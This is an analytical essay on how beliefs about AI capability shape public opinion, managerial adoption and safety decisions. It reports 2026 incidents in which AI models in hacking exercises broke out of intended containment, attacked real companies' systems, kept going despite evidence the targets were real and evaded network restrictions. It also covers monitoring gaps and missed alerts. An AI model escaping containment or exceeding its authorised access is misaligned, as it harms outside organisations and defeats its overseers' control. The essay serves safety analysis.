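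People may respond more to a demonstration of AI capability than to a predicted date for it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as regulating AI or taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This experiment comes closest to testing how beliefs about AI competence affect support for controls, but the workers may have reacted to the threat to their income rather than to the capability itself.

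Battiston and colleagues' experiment helps separate the two. In late 2024, they gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either no statement or one of three fictitious political statements about AI and automation. The optimistic statement described how these technologies would bring higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one described fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined both.

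| Statement | Change in the share who wanted politicians to intervene |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points |

All three changes from the 64% starting point are statistically significant. The optimistic and pessimistic statements both described a technology powerful enough to transform the economy, but they moved people in opposite directions. People's expectations of what AI would do to them seem to have mattered more than how powerful it sounded. However, the statements also promised matching policies, so some people may have been agreeing with the politician's plan. "Intervene" could also mean subsidising AI as well as restricting it. When people picked specific policies, all three statements raised support for constraints on big technology companies by similar, small amounts.

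*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Social Europe, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in eleven countries that varied what would happen when firms brought in AI. Support for strict rules was highest when workers lost jobs and firms made no extra profit, and much lower when AI also created new jobs.

Using AI can improve people's opinion of it without making them want less protection. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, some of whom used generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and did not see their own jobs as more at risk, but they supported progressive social policy more strongly. This fits Annenberg's finding that heavy users are more optimistic than other people and nearly as supportive of regulation, although the experiment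 measured support for social policy rather than for control over AI.

Researchers can also strengthen people's belief that AI is dangerous, at least for a while. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes experiments with over 10,000 people. Stories about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but they still worried more about present harms such as bias and disinformation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk on existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction) raised its median estimate of that risk from 50% to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so we can't assume the public at large would respond the same way.

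A new trial at Cornell, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, should add evidence on how beliefs affect policy preferences. The planned sample is 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. If support is measured with a yes-or-no question, comparing groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more, almost twice the largest effect Battiston and colleagues found.

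### From opinions to action

Public opinion constrains AI companies only if people act on it, and few do. When Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of real Change.org petitions, about 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. Judging by the signatures, a politician who relied only on the survey answers would greatly overestimate the pressure from voters.

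Beliefs about capability may have more effect on what companies buy. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed 2,000 American and British managers a video about AI's benefits for productivity, its potential to replace workers, or an unrelated subject. The video about replacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for one video. A drop of that size would move a manager from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom third. These are stated intentions, however, and a manager whose competitors are cutting costs with AI may buy it anyway.

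## Whether confidence in AI's limits is a safeguard

Believing that AI has limits can make an organization safer, but it doesn't always. A hospital that expects its scan-reading software to make mistakes will probably have a radiologist check every report. But a hospital that thinks its booking chatbot is too simple to do any damage may connect it to patients' records and never check what it does there.

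Underestimating an AI system can make a worthwhile precaution look like a waste of money. Suppose isolating a system from the internet costs $50,000, and a break-in by the system would cost $10 million. Isolation is worth the money if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. A manager who thinks the system is incapable of a break-in might put the chance at 0.1% and decide against isolation. If the true chance is 5%, the manager has accepted an average loss of $500,000 to save $50,000.

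### The case for doubt

Critics of AI hype, such as the linguist Emily Bender, see misplaced trust as the main danger. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" covers unrelated technologies, such as chatbots, chess programs and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. In Bender's view, grouping them is part of the marketing because it suggests that a single technology can do all of these things. A buyer might then trust a chatbot with medical questions partly because a different program is good at biology.

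On this view, doubt about AI's abilities protects people because those who expect errors keep checking the system's work, stay in practice by checking, and insist on keeping the right to override it. The argument depends on three things being true.

Doubting an AI is a safeguard only if it changes what people do. It did for the game-show participants who learned that their adviser was usually wrong, but the Greek teachers rated AI below a colleague and still corrected its harsh grades less than a colleague's. People also have to recognise the AI's errors. Otherwise they may override right answers, as people did with the lie detector. Dell'Acqua's theorem about the benefit of underestimating an AI fails for the same reason. Finally, the harm has to come through something that people check. A radiologist who reads every report protects patients from a wrong diagnosis, but not from software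 that leaks their scans.

The argument is therefore strongest for a system that only advises someone who knows the subject, and much weaker for an agent that can act before anyone reads its output.

### The case against doubt

Many writers on advanced AI worry more that people will underestimate it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the political left has dismissed language models as a kind of autocomplete, leaving others to debate a technology that could affect billions of people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related complaint about governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions moved far more slowly.

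This argument also depends on three premises. The first is that people take precautions only against things they think a system can do. The second is that the system can do something they ruled out, or will be able to before they reconsider. The third is that no other safeguard would stop it.

The first premise is often false. A developer who thinks a language model only guesses words may keep it away from a live database because guessing is a bad way to choose commands. The writers whom Transformer quotes are discussing what language models are, which is weak evidence about the precautions they would take with one. Someone who doubts a system's reliability has good reason to restrict its access. The danger comes from the more specific belief that the system couldn't do harm even with access.

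That belief is also hard to correct through experience. People who expect wrong answers soon find out how common they are. But if they think a system can't break out of a test environment, each day without an escape seems to confirm that belief, and they may not learn they are wrong until an escape happens.

### Capable systems and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but disagree with two common responses to it. The first is to expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle to changing society. They attribute this view to many AI executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore focus on slowing the technology. The second is to treat existing professions, rules and organisations as fixed and insist that AI fit around them.

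Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change slowly and that this will limit how quickly AI has an effect. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how trials could become faster and more efficient, whereas others stop at pointing out the delay. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour many kinds of defence and say resilience is the most neglected.

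They are most confident about limits on institutions, which makes their position safer than confidence that AI is weak. A hospital with backups and a practised recovery plan has some protection even if it misjudged its software. But slow adoption can't prevent harm from a system that nobody has adopted yet, and in 2026 several models reached real companies' systems while developers were still testing the models.

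### An open connection and a failed barrier

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

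Underestimating the models' skill is a poor explanation for this. Anthropic ran the exercises to find out how well the models could hack, and deliberately left off the safeguards used in its products. People were wrong about whether the environments were isolated. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and according to TechSpot, it called them a "failure of operational security".

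Anthropic also misjudged how the models would behave. Its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious, and it had never tested the models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its scope. In July, the company said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence stronger, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic was therefore roughly right about the models' competence but underestimated their danger.

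A separate incident supports this reading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a mistake about the connection can't explain these actions.

OpenAI's incident in July was different because the barrier was closed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in a cybersecurity test got around controls meant to isolate them, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested the barrier, but the models combined several previously unknown flaws. Relying on a barrier like this means assuming that the system behind it can't find a way through, so the mistaken belief about containment was also a mistaken belief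 about what the models could do.

Confidence in the barrier may also have left OpenAI without a second safeguard, monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, mainly its staff's use of frontier models and its largest training runs. The monitors did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

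Beliefs about capability don't fully explain whether people intervene, though. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier signs were. However capable they thought the models were, they couldn't have acted on a warning that never reached them.

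Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw the OpenAI breach mainly as a containment failure. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he reads Anthropic's incidents the same way and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. McKerchar's view fits Anthropic's four incidents well, since ordinary isolation would probably have prevented them, but it fits the OpenAI breach less well because isolation was in place and failed.

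Some people suspected the companies of using the break-ins as advertising. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst mockingly paraphrases Anthropic as boasting of three break-ins to OpenAI's one. AI companies do benefit from seeming to have powerful models. But Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted involvement, so the evidence for that break-in doesn't depend on OpenAI's word.

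The incidents were also too rare to notice by casual inspection. Six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first search led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in, and would probably have finished more confident in the barrier than before.

### Whether companies stop what they think is powerful

If a high opinion of a system makes people more willing to stop it, AI companies should be among the most willing, since few people think more highly of these models than the companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026, citing safety.

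OpenAI cited capability most directly in August, when it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Its stated reasons were the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Nobody can tell whether the higher estimate of Astra's capability would have been enough to cause the pause without the break-in.

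The next pause had a narrower cause. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI ended that run permanently and suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further. Training restarted on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing as a way to get the time the company needs to meet its safety standards.

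The company stopped this time because an assumption about containment had proved false, and the agent had done little damage. This is stronger evidence that companies stop after a visible failure than that they stop because they think highly of their model.

A company willing to pause for days can still be slow to stop a single run. In August, OpenAI introduced a rule that, after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule makes stopping the default for anyone who is unsure, so less depends on what they believe about the model. In September, however, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether it should have, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

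No specific incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also shows why believing AI is powerful can make people less willing to stop developing it. Amodei thinks AI is powerful enough that companies must slow down, but that stopping altogether would be wrong, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

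A higher opinion of a model changes a company's decision to continue only if it raises the expected harm by more than it raises the value of continuing. Suppose a six-week delay would cost the company $600 million and remove a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster, an expected saving of $500 million. The company carries on. If the model turns out to be twice as powerful, and both the cost of delay and the size of the disaster double, the company still carries on. But if an escape raises the chance of disaster to 2% and nothing else changes, the expected saving from delay is $1 billion and the company should stop.

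Both companies' decisions also have less flattering explanations. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut, though its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. Nobody outside the company can check the original start date, and new products still came out on schedule. The blog accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

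thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a broader objection. Anthropic hopes that its good example will lead rivals to adopt safer practices, but its own race towards superintelligence also encourages them to race. OpenAI, for its part, faced political pressure and a lawsuit from California over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. It also had a reason to draw attention to its sacrifice. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cites the competitive cost of its pause while arguing for common standards that would bind its rivals too.

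These motives can coexist with real concern. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that a White House adviser accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation, but judges that the company's leaders mean what they say. The harder problem is that both companies believed all year that their models were powerful, and spent most of it building stronger ones. The pauses show that people with this belief can stop for a few weeks, but are weak evidence that the belief causes them to stop.

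### How a limit goes out of date

In November 2024, The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reported that language models had made no major leap since GPT-4, released in 2023. Less than two years later, models were breaking into companies. If a manager had set an agent's permissions based on the 2024 view and never reviewed them, those permissions would now apply to a very different system from the one the manager had judged.

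AI companies have had to revise their expectations quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*). By August 2026, it had evidence that one might reach the next level up, "Critical". Beliefs about AI's limits may also be going out of date faster than they used to. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a barrier that would once have held against a year of progress would now hold for about six months, and a company that reviews its barriers every January would be unprotected from July.

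People are also slow to notice when an AI system has overcome a limit, because they stop giving it the tasks it has failed at. Repeated testing avoids this. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service the company had left connected for purposes such as logging. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks systems should be reassessed even within a single long task. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test but should have made a new one each time the agents gained a capability.

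Beliefs about danger go out of date too. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Someone who judges the newer models by Mythos 5 would overestimate their risk, although 30% is still high.

### When a true belief misleads

An accurate, up-to-date belief about an AI system's limits on one task can still mislead people about another. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Success at breaking into a computer, however, is easy to verify, because the agent either gets in or doesn't. Someone who read only about the rejected papers might therefore wrongly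 conclude that agents are not yet good enough to be dangerous.

An AI's weakness at one task can contribute to the harm it does through another. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the July incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for its answer in other companies' systems. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target, an assumption that a careful person would have questioned. The harm came from strong hacking skills combined with poor judgment, so a sceptic who expected foolish mistakes and an enthusiast who expected great skill would both have been right.

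The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an agent succeeds at a difficult break-in 1% of the time. A developer who tests the agent five times has a 95% chance of seeing only failures, and may reasonably report that it can't do it. If a company then runs 500 such agents, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. In OpenAI's test the agents also shared what they found, so one agent's success could help many others. Precautions against a break-in therefore have to allow for an agent's best attempt, even though its average performance is a good guide to how closely to check its answers.
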